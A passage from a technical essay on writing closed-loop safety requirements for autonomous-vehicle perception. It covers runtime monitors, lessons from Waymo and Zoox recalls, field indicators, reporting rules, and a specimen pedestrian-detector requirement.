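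The National Academies committee wants monitors, but its findings support the objection. In finding 3-5, the committee calls for every learned component to give calibrated estimates of its uncertainty, but calibration holds only if the calibration data resemble what the car meets later. According to finding 3-7, detectors of novelty and of departures from the operational design domain depend on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Engineers can leave some known novelties out of the training data and test whether the monitor notices them, but they can't know whether these are typical of the novelties the car will meet.

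One response is to have the monitor compare the detector with a second vision model. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the features inside a camera detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabeled images. They train a network to turn both sets of features into vectors that point the same way when the detector has found every person in the image. A wide angle between the vectors triggers a warning. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly always at a wide angle, so an unfamiliar image should produce a warning by default.

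On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With monitors that only checked for unfamiliar features in the detector, it found about 65%, barely better than with no monitor. This is good evidence that an outside model can help, although the detector still missed nearly one in six people in the accepted images.

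The warning by default worked less well. In the cartoons, sketches and other artistic images that the monitor accepted, the detector found only 12% to 37% of the people. Cars seldom encounter such images, but the monitor should have raised an alarm because they were unfamiliar. In the accepted photographs taken in rain, snow and fog, which matter more for driving, the detector found 71% of the people.

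It is also unclear how much a monitor gains from reading a system's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether internal access adds anything to a strong monitor that already has the relevant externally observable information. If it adds little, an outside monitor would be preferable because it shares less with the system it checks.

For solid obstacles, the lidar check in *Perception Simplex* is the stronger safeguard because it is not learned, so gaps in training data cannot affect it. It can still share a lidar sensor with the detector, and then neither can detect a pedestrian who returns no lidar points. No comparable check exists for classes, intentions and events, so learned monitors are the main option for these. They can be useful without being fully independent of the detector. A monitor that catches half of the detector's hazardous misses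 in time halves the harm from them, provided engineers measured that rate on the detector's real misses and the car's responses to false alarms do not add more harm.

### What to require of a monitor

A requirement must start with the time to alarm, because a correct alarm is useless if the car can no longer stop. In the 40 m example, the alarm must come and braking must begin within 1.4 s after the pedestrian appears if the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and within 0.7 s at 60 km/h. If the car waits for two signs before braking, both must come within that time. In the stopped-car scenario, a consistency monitor that waits for the tracker to drop the vehicle has only five frames, or half a second, before a crash becomes unavoidable.

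The delay comes from gathering enough evidence. Computing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the last stage of TRIM takes 0.16 ms. Yatbaz and colleagues measured which frames raised an alarm, not how soon the alarm came after a miss began, so their results do not show whether the monitor would meet either limit. Monitoring for fog or darkness is easier because the monitor can slow the car before any pedestrian appears.

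The limit on false alarms should depend on how the car responds to an alarm, and should be stated per hour of driving. Thirty-six false alarms an hour may be tolerable if the car only slows by 5 km/h. If the car makes an emergency stop, and the company accepts one needless stop in 100 hours, the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most one of 360,000 one-second windows, a rate 3,600 times lower. Like the detector's own target, the limit has to be met separately in rain and at night.

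The monitor's independence should also be measured, using the share of the detector's hazardous misses that the monitor catches in time. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at least 95%, the monitor must catch 59 hazardous misses in a row. At one hazardous miss every 28 hours, that takes about 1,600 hours of driving, and people then have to search the recordings for misses that raised no alarm. The test takes longer with a better detector, reaching 590,000 hours if hazardous misses occur only once every 10,000 hours.

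Simulation can supply misses faster, but testing a monitor that reads activations requires sensor data on which the detector really fails. Deleting a pedestrian from the detector's list, as many of the experiments above did, doesn't test such a monitor, because the network has still responded to the pedestrian. Once the cars are in service, engineers can also compare the monitor's alarms with the misses they later find across the fleet.

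Finally, the requirement must specify how the car responds to each alarm, including how much it slows, what further evidence makes it brake, and what allows it to speed up again. It should also cover failure of the monitor, since a monitor that has stopped working may raise no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. If the monitor fails, the car could, for example, continue at a speed that is safe without one, or pull over if no such speed is practical.

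## Using operating experience to correct the detector

Tests and runtime monitors miss some failures, which the operator discovers only when a car in service does something wrong. In the operational loop, the operator notices such an event, finds the part of the system that caused it, collects similar cases, and changes the detector, the planner or the conditions in which the cars may drive. The operator then tests the change, releases it in stages and checks that the events have become rarer.

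Four recalls by American operators between December 2025 and July 2026 show how well this works. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect. Driverless cars rarely have to go to a workshop when they are recalled, because the operator owns them and can update their software remotely.

### From the first event to the fix

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses whose stop arms were still out. Waymo described these events in a recall filing for 3,067 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first event it linked to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo detected the event by monitoring its fleet, although nobody had issued a citation. In October, its engineers investigated why such events had become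 more frequent.

Engineers can find the stage at fault by replaying a recording and correcting the data one stage at a time. If the car still behaves wrongly when the planner receives an accurate list of objects and events, at least part of the fault lies outside the detector. Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for the school buses, so they had detected something to stop for. Waymo traced the fault to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

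Engineers should next collect similar cases from the fleet's recordings, including buses that the cars handled correctly, so that they can find what distinguishes the failures. A detector retrained only on failures might also learn to report a stop arm on every parked bus.

Waymo's fault was a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. The priority feature had not caused this problem before the prediction software changed. Retraining a detector carries the same risk, because training adjusts the whole network and can undo something it had learned. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set and the retrained one misses 80. The new detector may have detected 50 of the pedestrians the old one missed, but missed 30 that the old one detected. Engineers need to examine those 30 separately. If most of them are wheelchair users, the update has created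 a hazard that engineers could not see from the total alone.

A regression test therefore has to rerun every kind of past failure and include the whole car. A test of the detector alone would have passed Waymo's August release. A closed-loop simulation in which a bus keeps its arm out for a minute might have exposed the fault, provided the prediction software treated the simulated bus like a real one. The engineers also have to keep some of the collected cases out of training and split the cases by place or date, because two frames of the same bus are nearly identical.

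Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for the bus. The process took eight weeks from the first known event.

Releasing in stages limits the harm from a bad update but reveals only frequent faults. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had received the August release first, those cars would have averaged about one citation every six weeks.

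### How much driving it takes to confirm a fix

Suppose the fleet drives another 14 million miles after a fix and receives 6 citations instead of 12. If the fix had no effect, each of the 18 citations was as likely to fall before it as after it. The chance that at least 12 fell before is the same as the chance of at least 12 heads in 18 coin tosses:

chance = the sum, for k from 12 to 18, of C(18, k) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 31,180 ÷ 262,144, or about 12%

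By the usual 5% standard, the company could not yet rule out luck as the reason the citation rate had halved. If citations continued at half the old rate, the company would have to drive about 43 million miles after the fix, with 18 citations, before the chance of seeing so few if the fix had made no difference fell to 5%. At 2 million miles a week, that would take five months.

The company needs less driving if it already knows the old rate well. To detect a halving of the rate, it then has to drive far enough to expect about 19 incidents at the old rate. A count of 12 or fewer would occur about one time in 20 if the fix did nothing, and about four times in five if it halved the rate. The required distance is 23 million miles for the school-bus citations and 190 million miles, or almost two years of driving, for a crash that happens once every 10 million miles. If the fix removed the citation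 problem entirely, 3.6 million miles without a citation would be enough to show that the rate had fallen.

The school-bus fix did not remove the problem entirely. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate, because a majority of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, since the fault lasted about two months before the fix was complete, while the later incidents could have come from a period of almost a year.

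Waymo has some evidence of a large fall in incidents. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying it has received no citations since March 2026. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks of that time, and the earlier rate would have produced more than 30 citations. This is strong evidence if police and school districts were issuing citations as readily as before. It doesn't explain the incidents between the fix and March.

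At least one of those had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it.

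The update to the priority feature could not have prevented this, because the error came from the human assistant. The software contributed by treating one answer as sufficient. Waiting for the detector to report that the arms had folded, or for a second assistant to agree, would have delayed the car briefly.

There may also have been another cause before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) counts six incidents there "since May", which suggests at least one happened months before the software change that Waymo blamed. An operator that finds one convincing cause still has to check whether it explains all the incidents. The operator also has to classify later incidents by cause, or an effective fix may look useless because an unrelated fault continues.

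### Safety performance indicators

An operator needs to decide what to count before anything goes wrong. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measured rates with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a rate crosses its threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

One indicator for a detector could be the rate of late pedestrian confirmations from the target-setting example, where the threshold is one dangerous encounter in 100,000.

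Another could measure how often the detector fails to report a school bus's extended stop arm in time for the car to stop, or loses it while it is still out. The threshold might be one failure per 10,000 stopped buses. Failures would be counted per stopped bus rather than per mile so that the detector would not appear to improve during school holidays.

The stop-arm indicator would probably have stayed within its threshold throughout Waymo's recall, because the fault was in the decision to move. An indicator for the whole car, the share of extended stop arms that it drives past, would have revealed the problem. If the car's indicator breaches its threshold and the detector's does not, engineers know to start by examining prediction, planning or remote assistance.

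Indicators for very rare failures also respond slowly. At the earlier rate of one dangerous pedestrian encounter every 100 hours, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week at 30 mph would need almost three years to record 100,000 encounters. At the threshold rate, those encounters would include just one failure. Confirming that a fix had halved that rate would take about 55 years.

A company can get an earlier warning by counting encounters with narrow margins, such as those in which the tracker confirmed the pedestrian with fewer than three frames to spare. If one encounter in 1,000 has a narrow margin, the same fleet could confirm in about half a year that the rate had halved. But this works only if narrow margins and complete failures have the same causes. An update that speeds up the tracker, for example, would widen many narrow margins but wouldn't help when the detector never reports the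 pedestrian.

### What the cars do not record

A detector's misses are hard to find in its log for the same reason that they are hard to catch with a runtime monitor. If the detector misses a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and lets the car pass, the car doesn't brake, no alarm sounds, and nobody has a reason to watch the recording. A low failure count can therefore mean either that the detector is good or that the company doesn't notice its errors.

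When a missed detection causes a collision, the error becomes visible. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024 with barriers such as chains and gates. Waymo's software had sometimes failed to detect these barriers. If the software had missed a chain beside the car's path instead of across it, the car would have passed without any sign of the error.

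A separate sensor or program can also reveal a miss. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stopped car might move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The cars also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff. Such a system can flag a collision that the main detector has missed, but not a person the car narrowly avoids.

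Operators and regulators learn of many failures from other people. The school-bus investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as its prompt. An Atlanta television station had broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. In Austin, the school district documented 19 incidents, and the bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, passed the district's complaint on to Waymo and asked whether the company had a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off.

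The two school districts' 25 incidents are about twice the 12 citations in Waymo's filing. The figures cover different periods, and some of the incidents may have had other causes, but the comparison shows that citations alone are a poor measure of how often such incidents happen. Outside reports are also incomplete, because they over-represent conspicuous events and places with cameras, and few bystanders would notice that a car detected a cyclist a second late.

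Re-analysing recordings can find some of these late detections. A computer in a data centre can run a larger detector than the car can, and it can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If the pedestrian is easy to identify at 15 m, the software can track her back through the recording to 40 m, where the car's detector missed her. Re-analysis is less likely to find someone whom no sensor recorded clearly, or a kind of object that both detectors fail to recognise.

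Recordings chosen only for hard braking, alarms or complaints cannot show how often the detector misses something without consequences, so people also need to watch a random sample that includes uneventful recordings. Finding rare failures this way takes many hours of viewing, so an operator might sample more heavily near schools or at night and correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall miss rate.

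Two sources together give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the company's monitoring finds 20 stop-arm incidents, a school district's cameras find 19, and 10 appear in both lists. The cameras' 19 incidents serve as a test of the company's monitoring, which found 10 of them, or 53%. If the monitoring also found 53% of all incidents, then

total incidents ≈ 20 × 19 ÷ 10 = 38

Together, the two lists contain 29 different incidents, so about nine are in neither. The estimate assumes that the sources are independent. If both are better at finding obvious incidents, the true total is higher than estimated.

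### Floods, closed lanes and smoke

The other three recalls involved events that are harder to define than an extended stop arm. They also led to different kinds of correction.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The detector had already reported the water, so improving its recall on floodwater would not have helped. The difficulty was choosing how to respond to an uncertain report. Stopping on a fast road for a shallow puddle is also hazardous, which may be why the software only slowed the car, though the filing doesn't give a reason.

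On the day of the event, Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. When it filed the recall in May, covering 3,791 cars, it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to submit an amended report describing that remedy. Restricting the cars was quick, but it replaced the problem of detecting floodwater with that of predicting which roads would flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

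The freeway recall began with detection failures in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

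Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated all three parts of the system so that its cars recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed down when they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 cars had the new software.

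The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes three cars entering a construction zone on 5 November and, the next day, another trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. Its new recall, 26E086, covered 4,488 cars and had no final fix by the end of the month.

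There were 13 incidents in 38 days before the June update and 11 in 40 days after it, but these counts aren't enough to conclude that the update had no effect. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, the number of freeway miles isn't public, and the later period begins with the autumn incidents rather than the release of the update. The incidents were also not independent, since 12 of the first 13 happened on two days. The calculation used for the school-bus citations treats every event as independent, so it would overstate the strength of the evidence here. Counting each closure once would be better, but it would leave very few events to compare.

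This clustering is a particular weakness of a fleet whose cars all run the same software. If one car misreads a set of cones, the next is likely to misread them too. The operator can use the first error to protect the other cars by closing that stretch of road to the whole fleet within minutes. But a person or another system must first notice the error, which is hard if the detector has reported an open lane.

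The series also shows how narrowly an operator can define "similar cases". The Phoenix incidents involved signs at ramps, the Bay Area incidents involved cones beside a lane, and on 6 November moving police vehicles blocked the road. Training on one of these situations may do little to help the detector recognize the others. Engineers could instead list all the ways people close a road, including flares, parked fire engines and an officer's raised hand, and test the detector on each one before the fleet encounters it.

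Zoox had only one event to learn from. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene not yet marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from remote staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that the software might not "detect and respond to heavy smoke", so the fault could involve both stages. Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released an update that improved detection and response in all 105 cars.

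Zoox found no similar event in its records, so road experience can't confirm this fix for a long time. One event is too few to tell whether such events happened once a month or once in ten years before the fix. The evidence has to come from closed-loop tests with smoke of different thicknesses, including tests with light smoke and steam, where the car should not stop.

| Recall | Detection changed? | Response changed? | Permitted conditions changed? | Later developments |
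|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | None described | Yes | None described | Most reported incidents came after the fix, and NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 |
| Waymo, flooded roads | None described | Not in the interim remedy | Yes | Waymo paused service in two states in May 2026 |
| Waymo, freeway construction | Yes | Yes | Yes, temporarily | Eleven more incidents, then a new recall and no freeway rides |
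| Zoox, heavy smoke | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an interim measure | No other such event when Zoox filed the recall |

### Reporting duties

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. They must report the more serious ones, including any in which the car hits a pedestrian, within five days. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened, and NHTSA received the required report five days later, on 28 January 2026.

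The order covers crashes, and none of the four recall filings describes a collision. A company may therefore not have to report under the order when its car passes a school bus moments after a child has crossed. Zoox reported its smoke event within five days because it operates under NHTSA's Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which has its own reporting obligations. Companies outside the program do not have those obligations.

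Recall law covers safety defects whether or not they have caused a crash. A manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA, and NBC Washington explains that this applies even if it has already deployed a fix. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus fault on 17 November 2025 and decided to conduct a recall on 2 December. The duty depends on the company finding the defect and judging it to be a safety matter, so it adds little when the company overlooks a defect or fails to recognize the danger.

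Recall filings can also help other operators, but these four contain limited technical detail. All four leave the cause field blank, although the school-bus filing explains the cause elsewhere. The flood filing gives the speed limit but not the water's depth or the car's speed, which another company would need to recreate the event in simulation. Such failures matter to more than one operator. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a week before the Zoox recall, the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

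The European Union links reporting to vehicle approval. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. These include some events without a crash, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Such a rule could cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, depending on how the approved domain describes closures.

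UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to systems that drive on motorways and similar roads with a human available to take over. It requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents, correct gaps that appear after the vehicles are on the road, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system. UN negotiators have since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which also covers monitoring and reporting in service. Under all these rules, a manufacturer cannot report a missed detection that neither its cars nor anyone else has noticed.

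## A closed-loop requirement written out

The sample requirement below is for a pedestrian detector in a car that drives at city speeds. It is based on the invented car in the 40 m example, so a real company would have to derive every number again for its own car, streets and tolerance of harm.

### A specimen for pedestrians

1. Conditions: The car drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day, at night and in light rain, where the road allows braking at 6 m/s². The detector runs at ten frames a second. The tracker confirms a pedestrian after four detections in a row and can bridge two misses. The planner is version 7.2, and the brakes act 0.3 s after confirmation.
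2. Deadline: A pedestrian is in view when the sensors have a clear line to at least half of her body. If she is in the car's path or moving into it, the detector may at first miss her for no more frames in a row than the table below allows. The tracker must confirm her within four further frames, whatever class the software gives her, and keep her until the car has stopped or she is clear.
3. Probability: The car breaks the deadline rule in fewer than one in 100,000 such encounters. The company shows this with 95% confidence, separately for day, night and rain, and without counting the monitor's help.
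4. Needless braking: The car brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for a pedestrian who isn't there at most once in 100 hours, also with 95% confidence.
5. Closed-loop tests: In each of the three conditions, the complete software drives 300,000 simulated encounters without breaking the deadline rule or hitting anyone. The encounters include people who cross away from crosswalks and every failure the company has already recorded. The company repeats 300 of them on a track, and in at least 95% of those the simulated and real confirmation times differ by no more than one frame.
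6. Monitor: A lidar check that involves no machine learning starts the brakes while the car can still stop, in at least 90% of the encounters in which the detector fails. If the monitor stops working, the car drives no faster than 30 km/h.
7. Field indicator: In service, the tracker confirms a pedestrian with fewer than three frames to spare in at most one encounter in 1,000. The company checks the count every quarter.
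8. Breach: Within 24 hours of a breach, the company limits the fleet to 40 km/h in the condition concerned. The limit stays until the company has found the cause and the corrected software has passed the closed-loop tests.
9. Changes: If the company changes the detector, sensors, computer, tracker, prediction module, planner, brakes, top speed or streets, it recalculates the table and repeats the closed-loop tests.

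| Speed | Misses allowed if she comes into view at 20 m | At 30 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| 40 km/h | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 50 km/h | The car cannot stop | 3 | 10 |

### The failure behind each clause

The numbers apply only to a car that meets the conditions. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car at 50 km/h has 8 frames instead of 14 to confirm a pedestrian 40 m ahead. If engineers change the tracker to require six detections in a row, the number of consecutive misses allowed at 50 km/h and 30 m falls from three to one.

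The table sets deadlines because average precision does not penalise detections that are correct but too late. One cell has no number because the car needs 20.2 m to stop from 50 km/h, so no detector could meet a deadline when someone steps out 20 m ahead. The planner must instead keep the car below 43 km/h wherever that could happen, even if the detector never misses a frame. The requirement also has to define "in view", because otherwise a company could excuse any late detection by claiming that the pedestrian was hidden.

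The probability has to hold separately in each condition because a good daytime record can hide a poor one at night. The same can happen with groups of people. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, calls this "risk transfer" and gives the example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Testing against the specimen requirement would not reliably reveal such a fault. The requirement could set a separate limit for each group, but each limit would add another 300,000 encounters to the tests.

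A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss a deadline, so the example requirement also needs a limit on needless braking, set here at one needless hard stop in 100 hours. Three hundred hours without one would be enough to show that the car meets this limit. Topan and colleagues, whose company sells simulation tools for self-driving cars, use a limit 100 times stricter, one failure in 10,000 hours, as an example for emergency braking at high speed. They consider replayed recordings sufficient for this kind of test because the false trigger is itself the evidence. Replay can reveal the first needless stop, but it can't show what the detector would report once the car had stopped in the middle of a junction.

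The closed-loop tests cover faults outside the detector. Uber's car in Tempe would easily have met a confirmation deadline, since it tracked the woman from more than 100 m away. It would still have failed a closed-loop test in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, because its software predicted the woman's path wrongly and then held back the brakes.

These tests are also the weakest part of the example requirement. The 300 track runs can show that the simulator is realistic in ordinary encounters, but not in the one encounter in 100,000 that the limit concerns. Topan and colleagues also suggest rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same software and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two results measures how unrealistic the simulator is. This would strengthen the evidence, though recorded drives also contain few of the rarest encounters.

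The monitor is there to catch misses that nobody foresaw, and the 30 km/h limit prevents a car from driving at full speed after its monitor has failed without any sign. The monitor is hard to test because the detector is required to fail so rarely. To demonstrate a 90% success rate with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 detector failures in a row, but a detector that meets its target fails at most about three times in 300,000 encounters. Testers would have to make the scenes darker or the lens dirtier until the detector had failed 29 times, and the monitor might do better on those failures than on the ones that occur in service. For this reason, the company is not allowed to count the monitor's help towards the detector's target.

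The field indicator shows whether the tests were realistic. The fleet in the earlier examples, which drives 2 million miles a week, has about 8,700 dangerous encounters a quarter. At the permitted rate, about nine of them would have a narrow margin. Chance alone would raise the count to 15 or more in about 3% of quarters, so 15 is a reasonable threshold for declaring a breach. If the true rate doubled, the count would have about a 75% chance of reaching 15 in a given quarter. A problem that occurs only at night would take much longer to detect, because fewer encounters happen then.

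The company has to agree in advance on how to respond to a breach, or its cars may keep driving as before while engineers look for the cause. Waymo's cars were still passing school buses while the company investigated the fault and prepared the update. A lower speed gives the tracker more frames, and the company can impose it before anyone knows what went wrong.

The list of changes is long because a change to almost any part of the car can invalidate the old results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a detector trained with one software library but run in the car with a lighter one. The lighter library stores the network's weights less precisely, which may make the detector less accurate even though nobody has retrained it. Repeating the tests is practical if the simulator is fast enough. At 20 s each, 900,000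 encounters are 5,000 hours of driving, which would take five hours on 1,000 machines simulating in real time.

### The same form for a school bus's stop arm

Most of the clauses have to change when the detector must recognise an event, such as a school bus extending its stop arm. A requirement for pedestrians is mainly about how soon the car notices them. With a stop arm, the car must also stay stopped while the arm is out, which may be a minute or more.

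The clause on conditions has to name the states in which the car drives, because their laws differ on when oncoming traffic must stop. It also has to define when an arm counts as extended, since the arm takes time to swing out. People label such borderline cases inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81% of the time on average.

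The deadline clause needs a second part. The table still applies while the car approaches the bus, but once the car has stopped, the dangerous error is reporting that the arm has folded when it hasn't. Suppose the detector makes this error in 1% of frames, and a wrong frame is followed by another 90% of the time. If the car moves off after the detector reports a folded arm for ten frames in a row, it will leave too early at about one in five one-minute stops. Reducing this to one in 10,000 stops would take 84 frames in a row, so the car would wait more than eight seconds after the arm had folded. A better rule would also require a different sign, such as the bus's red lights going out or the bus driving away.

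The probability is now per stopped bus. If the company uses the threshold from the earlier field indicator example, one failure in 10,000 buses, it needs 30,000 simulated stops in each condition without a failure. The limit on needless braking becomes mainly a limit on needless waiting, since a false report of a stop arm could leave the car stuck behind a parked bus. The limit might allow one wait of more than 30 s per 1,000 parked buses.

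The closed-loop tests need to include long waits, children who cross late, other drivers who pass the bus illegally (as five did in the Austin case), and a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. The lidar check does not help here. A substitute could look for flashing red lights, or use the map and the time of day to decide when the car should be cautious around a stationary bus. The substitute does not need to respond quickly once the car has stopped, because the safe response is for the car to stay where it is.

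The field indicator becomes the share of extended stop arms that the car drives past. Lowering the speed limit after a breach would do little, so the company would instead keep its cars off school-bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times. Only the last clause, on changes, can stay almost as it is, with new traffic laws added to the list.

### What the standards and methods ask for

Four published documents cover much of the same material. ISO 21448 deals with harm a car causes when nothing in it is broken, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, the American standard, calls for safety performance indicators. AMLAS, a University of York method that Paterson and colleagues describe, guides developers in building the safety case for a learned component.

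| Document | Does it fix a number for the detector? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | Find the conditions that cause failures without a fault, set a limit on the remaining risk, show that the car meets it, and look for new hazards after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Trace each requirement on the AI to a requirement on the car or a cause of failure, justify it, and report where the AI does not meet it |
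| UL 4600 | No | Build a safety case that covers a long list of topics, have it independently assessed, and track indicators in service |
| AMLAS | No | Work through six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment |

All four require a process and leave the numbers to the developer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe UL 4600 as part of a wider trend towards standards that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. This makes sense because the numbers depend so much on the car. A standard that allowed three missed frames would be too strict for a delivery robot and too lax for a fast, heavy vehicle.

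But a developer can follow the whole process and still choose a poor number. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. It starts well, from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and explains that the requirement should depend on how many detections the planner needs and on the car's stopping distance. It gives neither that acceptable number nor the calculation. It then requires the detector to correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.

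At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, an approach from 80 m lasts 57 frames, so a 5% per-frame miss rate might mean two or three harmless misses per sign. But a detector that missed one sign in 20 completely and detected the others in every frame would have the same miss rate. If the car passed one stop sign per mile, the detector would miss 50 signs in 1,000 miles. The specimen requirement avoids this problem by counting encounters instead of frames.

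The requirement on false detections is unclear as printed. It forbids the detector to report a sign that isn't there "with a probability > 99% per frame", which on one reading permits a false sign in 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues use the same example and give the limit as less than 1% in each frame, which is presumably what Hawkins means. Even with a 1% limit, how often a tracker confirms a false sign depends on how false detections are correlated between frames. If they are independent, a tracker that needs four in a row would confirm a false sign about once in 2,800 hours. If each false detection makes the next 90% likely, the same tracker would confirm about 26 an hour.

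Hawkins then combines the limits on misses, false detections and position (within 1.2 m of the true place) into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. He acknowledges that the developer must justify this step, for instance by showing that a box too far off to count towards the score also breaks the 1.2 m limit. Even then, the average would not show whether the misses came in a row. The fog test has a similar gap. The detector is meant to do at least as well as a competent human driver, but the test shows only that it keeps its score up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert that level into metres of visibility or compare the detector with a driver in the same haze.

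The worked example is more useful as a guide to records and data. Its images came from German roads, but the car was meant for British ones, so the developers had to remove signs that Britain does not use. There were also too few images of heavy rain, so they generated more. The specimen contains no clause on data, and a company using it would need one to explain why the detector passed or failed.

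AMLAS comes closest to the specimen's clauses on monitoring and change. Developers repeat its deployment stage whenever they update the component. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements during use, and offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still make sense. In one application, a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, use revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified, and they revised their hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues list precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that AMLAS gives no detailed method for writing such requirements.

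Bloomfield and colleagues offer one way to test the numbers a developer has chosen. Their templates for safety cases include "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater for the example requirement would be that the simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. The developer would have to answer it with evidence or lower its confidence in the result.

An example from Topan and colleagues may be the closest published equivalent to the specimen. It requires a driverless car to be free of camera errors "relevant to lane changes", with at most one failure in 10,000 hours. Like the specimen, it counts only errors that matter to a driving decision. Topan and colleagues also argue that every requirement should state how certain the evidence must be. They call their targets illustrative and do not show how they derived them.

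### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The same rules exist in two forms because the countries belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. That version is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

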